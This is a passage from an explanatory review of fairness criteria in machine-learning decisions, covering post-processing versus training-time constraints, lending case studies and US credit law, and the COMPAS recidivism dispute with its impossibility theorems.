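With a finer score, a lender can usually limit random decisions to a middle range of scores. It sets two cut-offs for a group, approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and decides at random in between. The same person can still get different decisions. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested ThresholdOptimizer, the post-processing tool in the software package Fairlearn. Its results changed between otherwise identical runs until Narla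 fixed the seed of its random number generator.

### When is the adjusted rule the best possible?

It may seem wasteful to train a predictor without regard to fairness and correct it afterwards. Hardt and colleagues proved that nothing is lost if the score is as good as it can be. The best possible score is

$$R^* = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid X, z\,]$$

which is the true probability of a good outcome given a person's recorded characteristics $X$ and group $z$. An optimal equal-opportunity rule can be built from $R^*$ and group membership alone, and so can an optimal equalized-odds rule.

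To see why, take any fair rule that uses all the characteristics. For each applicant, pick a random person from the same group with the same $R^*$, and apply the rule to that person's characteristics instead. Among people with the same group and $R^*$, the other characteristics don't help predict who will repay, so the substitution doesn't change the true positive rates, false positive rates or expected cost. The new rule depends only on $R^*$ and the group.

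Real scores are only estimates of $R^*$. For an estimated score $\hat{R}$, the method can produce a fair rule $\hat{Y}$ whose expected cost satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\hat{Y}, Y) \le \mathbb{E}\,\ell(Y^*, Y) + 2\sqrt{2}\; d_K(\hat{R}, R^*)$$

where $Y^*$ is the best fair rule and the cost of a decision is between 0 and 1. To find the distance $d_K$, take people in one group with one true label, and compare the shares who are above a cut-off under the two scores. $d_K$ is the largest difference over all groups, labels and cut-offs. If it is one percentage point, the extra cost is at most about 0.028.

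The guarantee is weak when the starting predictor is poor or keeps too little information. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed a case in which post-processing fails. In one version, half of all people have a good label, group membership matches the label 95% of the time, and one other characteristic matches it 90% of the time. The most accurate yes/no predictor uses group membership and ignores the other characteristic. Post-processing can then use only group membership, so it must give everyone the same chance of approval to equalize the rates, and half the decisions are wrong. A rule based on the other characteristic would have satisfied equalized odds with 10% of decisions wrong.

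### Building the constraint into training

The alternative is to require fairness while the model is learning. The method that Zafar and colleagues developed to remove disparate mistreatment works this way. A classifier such as logistic regression draws a boundary between people who get a positive decision and people who do not. Training moves the boundary to reduce errors, but a direct constraint on true positive rates makes the best position hard to find. Zafar and colleagues therefore constrain a substitute quantity:

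$$-c \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(z_i - \bar{z})\,\min\!\Big(0,\ \tfrac{1+y_i}{2}\,y_i\,d_\theta(x_i)\Big) \;\le\; c$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $z_i$ is 0 or 1 depending on the group, $\bar{z}$ is its average, and $y_i$ is 1 for a good label and −1 for a bad one. $d_\theta(x_i)$ is the person's signed distance from the boundary, negative on the refusal side. The minimum is $d_\theta(x_i)$ for people with a good label whom the classifier refuses, and zero for everybody else. The sum is the covariance between group membership and these wrongful refusals, and a smaller $c$ forces it closer to zero.

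They compared this method with post-processing on 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's recidivism data. The table converts their results so that not reoffending is the good label and a prediction of not reoffending is the benefit. Each gap is the rate for white defendants minus the rate for Black defendants, in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in TPR | Gap in FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
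| No constraint | 66.8% | 18 | 30 |
| Equal opportunity, in training | 66.0% | 6 | 14 |
| Equal opportunity, post-processing | 65.9% | 2 | 8 |
| Equalized odds, in training | 66.1% | 3 | 11 |
| Equalized odds, post-processing | 64.5% | −1 | 1 |

For equal opportunity, both methods reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, and post-processing left the smaller gap. For equalized odds, the training method was more accurate, but it left an 11-point gap in false positive rates, while post-processing left almost none. Zafar and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to the small amount of training data. The substitute quantity may also contribute. It averages over the whole group and gives more weight to people far from the boundary, so it can be zero even when the true positive rates differ.

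Methods that leave different gaps between groups are hard to rank, so Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared them at the same gap. They trained 11,000 models, some with no fairness method and others with one of five methods that alter the data or the training. In each test, they chose each model's group cut-offs for accuracy alone, took the most accurate model, and then adjusted its cut-offs to allow larger or smaller gaps. At every size of gap, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as all the others, within the margin of error.

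Moritz Hardt helped invent post-processing, so he is not neutral, but the comparison is large enough to be fairly convincing for tables of census and health-survey data. Cruz and Hardt tested equalized odds, not equal opportunity by itself, and did not test images or text. In two of the five main census tests, the most accurate starting model was built with a fairness method that alters the data, and in a third, with one that alters the training. Such methods can therefore still help produce better scores. Combining them with post-processing seems to help less than one might hope, since in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), training with a constraint and then post-processing generally gave results between those of the two methods used separately.

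### How much accuracy must a fair rule give up?

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derived a formula for the most accurate equal-opportunity rule. Without a constraint, the most accurate rule approves anyone whose chance of a good outcome is above 50%. If group A has the higher true positive rate under that rule, the new cut-offs are

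$$\text{cut-off}_A = \frac{1}{2 - t/m_A}, \qquad \text{cut-off}_B = \frac{1}{2 + t/m_B}$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the numbers of people with a good label in each group, as shares of all applicants in both groups. The adjustment $t$ is the smallest one that brings the gap in true positive rates down to the permitted level.

Suppose the lender in the example cared only about accuracy. With a 50% cut-off, the true positive rates would be 86% in group A and 75% in group B. Since $m_A$ is 0.3 and $m_B$ is 0.2, an adjustment of $t = 0.1$ moves the cut-off to 60% for group A and 40% for group B. The lender then refuses the 110 people in group A who score exactly 60%, which lowers group A's rate to 75%, the same as group B's. Of those 110 people, 66 would have repaid and 44 would have defaulted, so the adjustment adds 22 wrong decisions.

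The lender could also close the gap by leaving group A alone and approving 110 of the 150 people in group B who score 40%, which would raise group B's rate to 86%. On average, 44 of the 110 would repay and 66 would default, so this also adds a net 22 wrong decisions. Taking loans away from group A and offering more to group B both satisfy equal opportunity and are equally accurate here, so neither criterion determines which the lender should choose.

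Zeng and colleagues also proved that the minimum error rate is a convex function of the permitted gap. Closing the last few percentage points of a gap therefore raises the minimum error rate at least as much per point as closing the first few. A lender that accepts a small gap may avoid the steepest increase in errors.

To measure how close a real model is to this limit, we need to estimate the limit. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, do this without training a new classifier. They need only each person's group and *soft label*, the probability that the person's true label is good. They use part of the data to estimate the cut-offs for a given $t$, and the rest to estimate the error rate and the gap. Repeating this for different values of $t$ traces the whole trade-off.

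A group's estimated true positive rate is the sum of the soft labels of the people above the cut-off, divided by the sum for the whole group. In the lending example, the 500 people in group A with a score of 90% contribute 450 and the group's total is 600, so the estimate is 75%. This calculation doesn't require knowing which applicants repaid.

Sharma and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, on images labelled by several people, and on the Adult census data. For equal opportunity, the estimated minimum error was lower than the error of every competing method. Many of those methods had errors well above the minimum even when they were not required to be fair, which suggests that some of the error that seems to come from making them fair is actually due to a weaker model.

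The mathematical guarantees assume that the soft labels are the true probabilities, but on the Adult data they came from a logistic regression. If that model is overconfident, the estimated minimum will be too low. The guarantees also apply to one fixed value of $t$ at a time, whereas the search chooses its values from the data.

### What the method needs

To choose the cut-offs, a lender needs the score, group and true label of past cases, but not the income, debts or other characteristics behind the score. Small samples can make it hard to equalize the true positive rates, however. Woodworth and colleagues give the example of a sample with two qualified people in one group and three in the other. The true positive rate can be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second, so the rates can match only if the rule approves all the qualified people or none of them.

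They also give a sample size that is always enough to distinguish a rule with no gap in either rate from one with a gap of at least 10 percentage points. If the rarest combination of group and label makes up 5% of the records, this size is about 207,000 records for 95% confidence. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer records will often be enough.

The past cases should also be ones the model was not trained on. Narla used post-processing to equalize selection rates in a model that predicted student performance. When the tool set its cut-offs on the model's training records, which the model had fitted perfectly, the gap between the sexes on new records grew from 23.5 to 36.3 percentage points. When it set them on separate records, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

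Post-processing requires the lender to know the applicant's score and group when it makes a decision. Sometimes the lender does not know the group, and even if it does, the law may not allow different cut-offs for different groups. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) adapts post-processing to cases where group membership is recorded only in a form altered to protect privacy. Training with a constraint requires data on group membership, but this data does not have to be used when decisions are made. On artificial data, Zafar and colleagues found that leaving it out at the decision stage usually lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

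## What does equal opportunity do in lending?

Hardt and colleagues tested their criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, taken from data behind a Federal Reserve report to Congress. They calculated how much a hypothetical lender could have earned under five rules, and which applicants would have qualified under each.

### Five rules for one set of scores

The scores run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower risk. The study labels a person a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months. It compares four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic. The lender in the study breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting. That was the non-default rate at a score of 620, a common cut-off for loans at the best interest rates. Approving a defaulter costs this lender about 4.6 times as much as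 refusing a non-defaulter.

| Rule | How it sets the cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each group, the score at which 82% of its members do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One score for everyone, at which 82% of all people do not default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same share of non-defaulters qualifies in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The same shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters qualify in each group | 80.2% |
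| Demographic parity | The same share of each whole group qualifies | 69.8% |

Among people who would not default, Black people are much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people under the first two rules, but more likely under demographic parity. The equal-opportunity cut-off for each group lies between its maximum-profit cut-off and its demographic-parity cut-off. Equal opportunity costs the lender 7.2% of its profit, compared with 30.2% for demographic parity.

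Equalized odds is expensive because the scores predict default better for white people than for the other three groups. Under equal opportunity, the lender can use this extra accuracy to turn away more white defaulters, so defaulters from minority groups get loans more easily than white defaulters. Equalized odds forbids that difference and makes it slightly harder for non-defaulters in every group to get a loan.

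Like Cole, Hardt and colleagues argue that equal opportunity makes the decision maker bear the losses from poor predictions, and they apply the argument to small groups. A lender that only maximizes profit may not bother to work out which members of a small group would repay, because it loses little by refusing most of them. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve more members of the group, and the lender bears the losses from those who default until it finds better data.

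The incentive may be weak. The lender's losses are roughly proportional to the size of the group, so a very small group gives it little reason to invest. (Equalized odds gives a stronger incentive, because poor predictions for even a tiny group worsen the lender's decisions about everyone.) A lender can also shift the burden to applicants. The lender in the previous section that had only yes/no decisions met equal opportunity with the smallest loss by refusing 70% of the people it would have approved in group A.

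### Default on any account is not default on the new loan

The 92.8% figure depends heavily on the choice of label. People with a score of 620 had an 18% chance of defaulting on some account, but only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a given new loan. About 16 of every 18 people counted as defaulters at that score would therefore have repaid the new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader label because it shows the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds more clearly.

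A lender cares mostly about whether its own loan is repaid, and with that label equal opportunity would probably cost much more. Suppose that at every score the chance of defaulting on a new loan is a ninth of the chance of defaulting on any account, as it is at 620. The most profitable cut-offs and the relative cost of demographic parity stay the same. But nearly everyone in every group now has the good label, so a group's true positive rate is almost the same as its selection rate. Equal opportunity then requires nearly equal selection rates and costs nearly as much as demographic parity. The case study, whose scores are more than twenty years old, is therefore best read as an illustration of how the rules differ, not as an estimate of what equal opportunity would cost a bank today.

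### What loans do to later credit scores

A loan can leave the borrower worse off, because defaulting lowers their credit score and makes it harder to borrow again. Liu, Dean, Hardt and colleagues (2018) modeled this effect in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* to find out whether fairness criteria help the groups they are meant to protect.

In the model, a person with score $x$ repays with probability $\rho(x)$. Repayment changes the score by $c_+$, which is positive, and default changes it by $c_-$, which is negative. The expected change from a loan is

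$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,\big(1-\rho(x)\big)$$

and the average change for a whole group is

$$\Delta\mu = \sum_x n(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

where $n(x)$ is the share of the group with score $x$ and $\tau(x)$ is the chance that the lender approves them. People who get no loan keep the score they had. Liu and colleagues say that a policy does *active harm* to a group if $\Delta\mu$ is negative, and *relative harm* if $\Delta\mu$ is lower than it would be under a lender that only maximized profit.

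In their simulations, repaying a loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. We can apply these numbers to group B from the previous section, where 400 of the 1,000 applicants would repay.

| Loans to group B | Repaid | Not repaid | Average change in group B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
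| 100 (no constraint) | 90 | 10 | +5.25 |
| 450 (equal opportunity) | 300 | 150 | 0 |
| 500 (as many as group A) | 320 | 180 | −3 |

Equal opportunity gets loans to 210 more people who repay them, but also to 140 more who default. The extra defaults subtract more points than the extra repayments add, which eliminates the group's average gain of 5.25 points. If the lender instead kept all 500 of group A's loans and equalized the selection rates, group B's average score would fall.

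In general, as a lender works down from the safest applicants, the group's average gain rises to a peak, then shrinks, and may eventually become a loss. Liu and colleagues assume that lenders are more cautious than borrowers need to be, because a lender can lose the whole sum but gains only the interest. Under this assumption, a lender that maximizes profit stops before the average gain becomes a loss, and often before the peak. A fairness criterion that somewhat increases lending to the disadvantaged group will then help that group, but one that increases it far more will hurt them.

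Both equal opportunity and demographic parity can lead a lender to lend too much to the disadvantaged group. The risk is greatest when that group is a small part of the population, because most of the lender's profit then comes from the larger group, and the lender would rather make bad loans to the small group than give up good loans to the large one. Liu and colleagues found settings in which demographic parity does harm and equal opportunity helps, and settings in which the reverse is true. If the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but one is shifted lower, equal opportunity tends to be safer because it raises lending by less.

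Equal opportunity can also *reduce* lending to the disadvantaged group, which demographic parity never does if that group starts with the lower selection rate. This can happen when the group contains a few very safe applicants and many very risky ones. Take a lender that needs a two-thirds chance of repayment, and suppose its applicants are as follows:

- Of 1,000 people in the disadvantaged group, 300 have a 90% chance of repaying and 700 have a 10% chance.
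- Of 2,000 people in the other group, 900 have a 90% chance and 1,100 have a 60% chance.

Without a constraint, the lender approves everyone with a 90% chance of repaying. It selects 30% of the disadvantaged group and 45% of the other group, but the true positive rate is higher in the disadvantaged group (79% versus 55%), because many of the other group's would-be repayers have a 60% chance of repaying and are rejected. The cheapest way to equalize the true positive rates is to cut the disadvantaged group's loans from 300 to about 208.

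Liu and colleagues then ran the model on the 2003 scores of Black and white people only. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score. Equal opportunity and profit maximization changed that average by about the same amount, and neither caused active harm. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the bank lent so cautiously that no rule caused active harm.

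These results are good evidence that a fairness criterion can harm the people it is meant to help, but weak evidence about how often that happens. The researchers chose the 75-point gain and the 150-point loss instead of estimating them from data. They also used the rate of default on any account as the chance of default on the new loan, which probably makes the simulated harm too large. The model counts only the change in a borrower's credit score and leaves out other benefits, such as the value of a car or house bought with the loan.

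Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender with a good model of outcomes could skip fairness criteria. It would set a limit on how much profit to give up, then choose the lending rate that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most within that limit.

They also show that fairness criteria are more likely to help when errors in the scores lead a bank to underestimate how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay, and so to lend that group too little. Whether American credit scores contain this kind of error is an empirical question.

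### What newer credit data show

In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. They used VantageScore 4.0, a common credit score that ranges from 300 to 850. In 2020 the average score was 719 for white people, 670 for Hispanic people and 621 for Black people.

Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people. The score therefore underestimates Black borrowers' risk, at least as credit records measure it. The case for fairness criteria in Liu and colleagues' model would be stronger if the score overestimated that risk instead.

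The result reverses when we compare people with the same outcome. Horwich (2026), in *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, describes the study's findings for people who had no delinquencies either before or after the date of the score. At age 25, Black people in this group had scores more than 30 points lower, on average, than white people in the group. Hispanic people's scores were 13 points lower and Asian people's were 10 points higher. The gap for Black people shrinks by more than half by middle age but does not disappear.

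These gaps are in average scores, which Kleinberg and colleagues' balance condition compares, not in true positive rates, which would depend on where a lender set its cut-off. Still, if one group's reliable payers tend to have lower scores, a single cut-off will usually exclude a larger share of them. The spotless records are also a stricter condition than a good label, which concerns only what happens after the decision. Bakker and colleagues report that gaps in scores remain when they control for later delinquency alone.

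Their study gives another reason to be careful about using default on any account as the label. Among young adults, the most common source of serious delinquency was unpaid bills for services such as phone, television, electricity and gas, followed by medical bills. Student loans, credit cards, car loans and mortgages accounted for a much smaller fraction, so many people labeled as defaulters may never have missed a payment to a bank.

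*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) found a similar error in one lender's estimates of risk. The study examined 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. It compared annual returns across groups, on the theory that a lender that prices risk correctly should earn similar returns from each. The lender earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and it earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. Black borrowers and men had therefore paid less than their risk justified.

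The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the same applicant information, which did not include race or gender. The substitute underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women. Adding race and gender corrected both errors, but they estimate it would also lower the approval rate by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raise it by 1.5 points for women. Some of the Black applicants newly denied loans would presumably have repaid them, so a better-calibrated model would probably give Black applicants a lower conditional group benefit. The audit cannot confirm this because it covers loan pricing, not whether the lender approved the right people.

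Direct measurements of true positive rates in real lending are harder to find. Coots and colleagues write that audits most often use the "adverse impact ratio", which divides one group's approval rate (or average interest rate) by another's. For approvals, this ratio compares unconditional group benefits.

Some studies that refer to equal opportunity measure something else. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) applies the term to credit default across income groups, but it treats default as the positive outcome. Its "true positive rate" is therefore the share of defaulters whom the model identifies. If repayment were the positive outcome, that share would be 100% minus the false positive rate. A lender could equalize it across groups and still reject most of the applicants in one group who would have repaid.

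Researchers have also started to test language models on lending decisions. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) uses loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States, and defines equal opportunity in the standard way, as equal true positive rates for women and men. It also varies the format of each applicant's details. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt improved predictions more on the American data than on the German data. Since performance depends so much on the applicants and the prompt, a lender could not rely on a true positive rate measured with different ones.

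### Applicants who never got a loan

A lender never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate its true positive rate. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that even for approved applicants, the lender doesn't learn the outcome until the loan ends.

A lender can't compare true positive rates across groups using its loan book alone. The book includes only people who got loans, so everyone in it who repaid was approved, and the rate comes out at 100% for every group.

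Credit-scoring specialists have worked on this problem for decades under the name *reject inference*. One approach is to check how people refused by a lender repaid their other debts. The 2003 scores come with outcomes of this kind, since they cover default on any account, including accounts held by people whom a particular lender refused. But this approach leaves out people who could not get credit anywhere, and someone who kept up with a small credit card bill might not have kept up with a large loan.

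A lender can also approve a random sample of applicants below its cut-off and see whether they repay. This gives the most trustworthy answer, but the lender loses money on the extra defaults.

The cheapest option is to fit a model to the borrowers who got loans and use it to predict whether the other applicants would have repaid. Coots and colleagues used a similar method to study whether Black borrowers and men got better prices by shopping around. They trained a model on people who had taken out loans and predicted the lender's returns if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer. They acknowledged that some of these predictions were extrapolations. Predictions about people the lender refused are riskier still, because those people differ more from the borrowers in the data.

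An error in these predictions distorts the estimated true positive rate. In the previous section's example, the lender with no fairness constraint approved 100 people in group B, of whom 90 repaid. According to its scores, 310 of the 900 people it refused would also have repaid, so its true positive rate is 90 out of 400, or 22.5%. If the scores were too optimistic and only 248 of those refused would have repaid, the actual rate would be 90 out of 338, or 26.6%, and the lender would think it was treating group B's repayers worse than it was.

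Bakker and colleagues' findings suggest that American lenders could easily make this mistake. A lender that assumes refused Black applicants would repay at the average rate for their score will overestimate how many of them would have repaid. It will then overestimate how far the true positive rate for Black applicants falls below the rate for white applicants.

### What US law allows

Equal opportunity usually requires a different cut-off for each group, which conflicts with American law. Coots and colleagues explain that courts have read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act as prohibiting *disparate treatment*, which includes any lending decision intentionally based on race or gender. They think a lender could not lawfully use even their corrected risk model, although it was more accurate for every group that the original had misjudged. A lower cut-off for Black applicants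 would use race more openly than that model does.

Courts have also read both statutes as prohibiting *disparate impact*, in which a policy that does not mention race or gender still leaves one group worse off. A plaintiff has to identify a policy that causes a statistically significant gap between groups. The lender then has to show that it needs the policy for a legitimate purpose, and according to Coots and colleagues, courts have accepted only the purpose of assessing creditworthiness. The test is whether differences in risk explain a gap in outcomes, such as approval rates, and it does not require equal true positive rates. A lender with accurate risk estimates and a single cut-off could pass, even if it refused a far larger share of the applicants who would have repaid in one group than in another.

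In 2026 the federal government abandoned the disparate impact test for most consumer credit. On April 22 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule, effective July 21, that removes the test from the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to KPMG (2026), the bureau reasons that the statute prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, and that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action. The law firm Husch Blackwell notes in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* that the bureau had never taken this position before, and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

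Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading. The rule does not change the text of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans.

The same rule restricts special purpose credit programs, which had been the clearest legal way to lend on different terms to different groups. These programs let lenders design loans for people whom ordinary lending serves badly. The law firm Venable explains in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) that for-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies.

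Neither the old regulation nor the new one requires lenders to equalize true positive rates. A lender that wanted to do so could try to train a single model with a fairness constraint and leave race out of its decisions, though a court might still object to the use of race in training. Outside mortgage lending, the lender would also have to estimate each applicant's race, because the law generally prohibits asking about it. The platform in Coots and colleagues' audit estimated race from surnames and addresses, a method regulators have also used. Coots and colleagues warn that such estimates may make racial disparities look considerably smaller than they are.

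## Can a recidivism score treat non-reoffenders equally and still mean the same thing in each group?

The best-known dispute about equal opportunity concerns COMPAS, a recidivism score. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, and its defenders replied that a given score meant about the same thing for Black and white defendants. Both claims were largely right. Researchers soon proved that no imperfect score can fully meet both sides' standards when base rates differ between groups. Equal opportunity alone is a weaker requirement, and a court can often meet it with a calibrated score, although doing so involves a tradeoff.

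### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica chose Broward County because it is large, used COMPAS mainly for pretrial decisions, and is in a state with strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office supplied the scores of everyone assessed in 2013 and 2014, and ProPublica matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong. ProPublica counted people as reoffenders if they had a new arrest within two years.

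COMPAS labels scores from 1 to 4 as low. As before, a low score counts as the benefit. The percentages follow from ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reoffenders who had a low score (TPR) | 990 of 1,795 (55%) | 1,139 of 1,488 (77%) |
| Reoffenders who had a low score (FPR) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Low scorers who did not reoffend | 990 of 1,522 (65%) | 1,139 of 1,600 (71%) |
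| Medium and high scorers who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| Base rate of not reoffending | 1,795 of 3,696 (49%) | 1,488 of 2,454 (61%) |

ProPublica objected mainly to the 21-percentage-point gap in conditional group benefit in the first row. It also objected to the gap in the second row, where white defendants who reoffended were more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have a low score. COMPAS therefore violated equalized odds as well as equal opportunity, and both gaps favored white defendants.

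Changing the cut-off does not remove the gap. If only scores from 8 to 10 count as high, 84% of Black non-reoffenders and 95% of white non-reoffenders avoid a high score. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found unequal error rates across the whole range of cut-offs. Criminal records explain only part of the difference. Among non-reoffenders, the odds of a score above 4 were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

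Northpointe, which made COMPAS, defended the tool using the comparison in the fourth row. When COMPAS marked someone as a risk, it was right about equally often for both races. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp tested for calibration and concluded, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias. Later checks support their finding on calibration. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

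Replying to Northpointe, ProPublica accepted that the tool classified both races correctly at about the same rate, but argued that things look very different to defendants it wrongly classifies as future criminals. The two sides calculated their rates over different groups. Northpointe looked at how many people with similar scores reoffended, which is what a judge reading a score wants to know, while ProPublica looked at the scores given to people with the same outcome. Which comparison matters morally is a separate debate. In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Long (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

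The third row is less favorable to COMPAS than the fourth, because Black defendants with low scores reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants with low scores did. This can happen even if every individual score is calibrated, because a 4 carries more risk than a 1 and the two groups may have different mixes of scores within the low band (1 to 4).

According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's data also include too many reoffenders, which puts the two-year recidivism rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. This error matters more for Northpointe's comparison than for ProPublica's because it distorts the third and fourth rows of the table, where the denominators mix people with different outcomes. It has little effect on the first two rows, where everyone in the denominator has the same outcome.

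### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can satisfy calibration within groups and two balance conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The balance conditions require that non-reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and that reoffenders do too.

Kleinberg and colleagues score people by their estimated chance of reoffending, but the proof also works with the chance of *not* reoffending, so that a higher score is better for the defendant. Suppose $\mu$ of the $N$ people in a group will not reoffend. If 100 people in the group have a score of 70%, their scores add up to 70, and calibration means that 70 of them will not reoffend. The same is true at every other score, so the whole group's scores must add up to $\mu$.

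Now let $y$ be the average score of the group's non-reoffenders and $x$ the average score of its reoffenders. The total score is then $\mu y + (N-\mu)x$, and since calibration fixes this total at $\mu$,

$$\mu y + (N-\mu)\,x = \mu$$

Dividing by $N$ and writing $\pi$ for the base rate $\mu/N$ gives

$$y = 1 - \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,x$$

This is the equation of a line, and every calibrated score for the group lies on it. The line passes through the point $x = 0$, $y = 1$, where every reoffender scores 0 and every non-reoffender scores 1. Its slope depends only on the base rate.

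In the court example, where the base rates are 80% and 50%, the line is $y = 1 - x/4$ for group A and $y = 1 - x$ for group B. The balance conditions require both groups to have the same $x$ and $y$, but the lines meet only at perfect prediction. For example, if reoffenders average 40% in both groups, non-reoffenders must average 90% in A and 60% in B.

When the base rates are equal, the two lines are identical, so the conflict disappears. A court could then satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but that score would be useless for deciding whom to release.

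The theorem applies to any scores, whether a judge or a computer produces them. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Suppose non-reoffenders in the court example have the same average score in both groups, but the averages for reoffenders may differ by up to 5 percentage points. The two equations then require non-reoffenders to average at least 98%.

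### The same conflict in yes/no decisions

Chouldechova derived a similar result for decisions instead of scores. It uses the *positive predictive value* (PPV), which here is the share of released people who do not reoffend:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

Chouldechova's PPV is the share of high scorers who *do* reoffend, because the paper codes reoffending as the positive outcome. The formula has the same form under either coding, since it only relates the counts in a two-by-two table. When not reoffending is the positive outcome, the number of reoffenders released equals the number of non-reoffenders released times $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$, and the other terms turn those numbers into rates.

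Under the original policy in the court example, the PPV is 92% in group A (600 of 650) and 75% in group B. The formula correctly gives a false positive rate of 25% for both groups (4 × 1/12 × 0.75 for group A and 1 × 1/3 × 0.75 for group B).

The policy therefore has equal error rates, but people released from A are less likely to reoffend than people released from B. If two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, their true and false positive rates cannot both match unless the court releases no reoffenders or no non-reoffenders. To reach a PPV of 92% in B while still releasing 375 of its non-reoffenders, the judge could release only about 31 reoffenders, down from 125, which would require much better predictions for B.

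Without better predictions, Chouldechova's options are to accept unequal error rates among reoffenders, unequal error rates among non-reoffenders, or unequal predictive values. The first would require a drastic change in Broward County. Suppose Black non-reoffenders got low scores as often as white non-reoffenders, and a medium or high score were as reliable for Black defendants as it was for white defendants. COMPAS would then have to give low scores to about 70% of Black reoffenders, compared with 28% in ProPublica's data.

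Chouldechova suggests that unequal predictive values may sometimes be the best option, because even a small difference in them allows a much wider range of error rates. A court can create that difference by using a different cut-off for each group.

Chouldechova also worked out what the gap would mean for punishment. Suppose a low score brings the minimum penalty and any other score brings the maximum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is

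$$(t_{\max} - t_{\min})\,(\text{TPR}_{\text{white}} - \text{TPR}_{\text{Black}})$$

If the two penalties were 12 months apart, the gap in ProPublica's data would mean about two and a half extra months, on average, for Black defendants who would not have reoffended. Real judges do not follow such a simple rule, but the formula shows how a gap in conditional benefit becomes a gap in time served when judges rely heavily on the score.

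### What a calibrated score can still do

Neither result rules out equal opportunity with a calibrated score. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem assumes that average scores are equal across groups, both among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders. Equal opportunity requires only that non-reoffenders in each group receive favorable decisions at the same rate.

A court could keep its scores calibrated and use a separate cut-off for each group, as in the lending example. But two people with the same estimated risk might then get different decisions because they belong to different groups.

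A single cut-off can sometimes work too, if the court changes the scores. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, required the scores to be calibrated and the resulting decisions to have equal error rates. Their approach can be applied to the original policy in the court example by giving each group just two scores:

| | Score of people the policy releases | Score of people the policy detains |
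|---|---|---|
| Group A | 92% (600 of 650 would not reoffend) | 57% (200 of 350 would not reoffend) |
| Group B | 75% (375 of 500 would not reoffend) | 25% (125 of 500 would not reoffend) |

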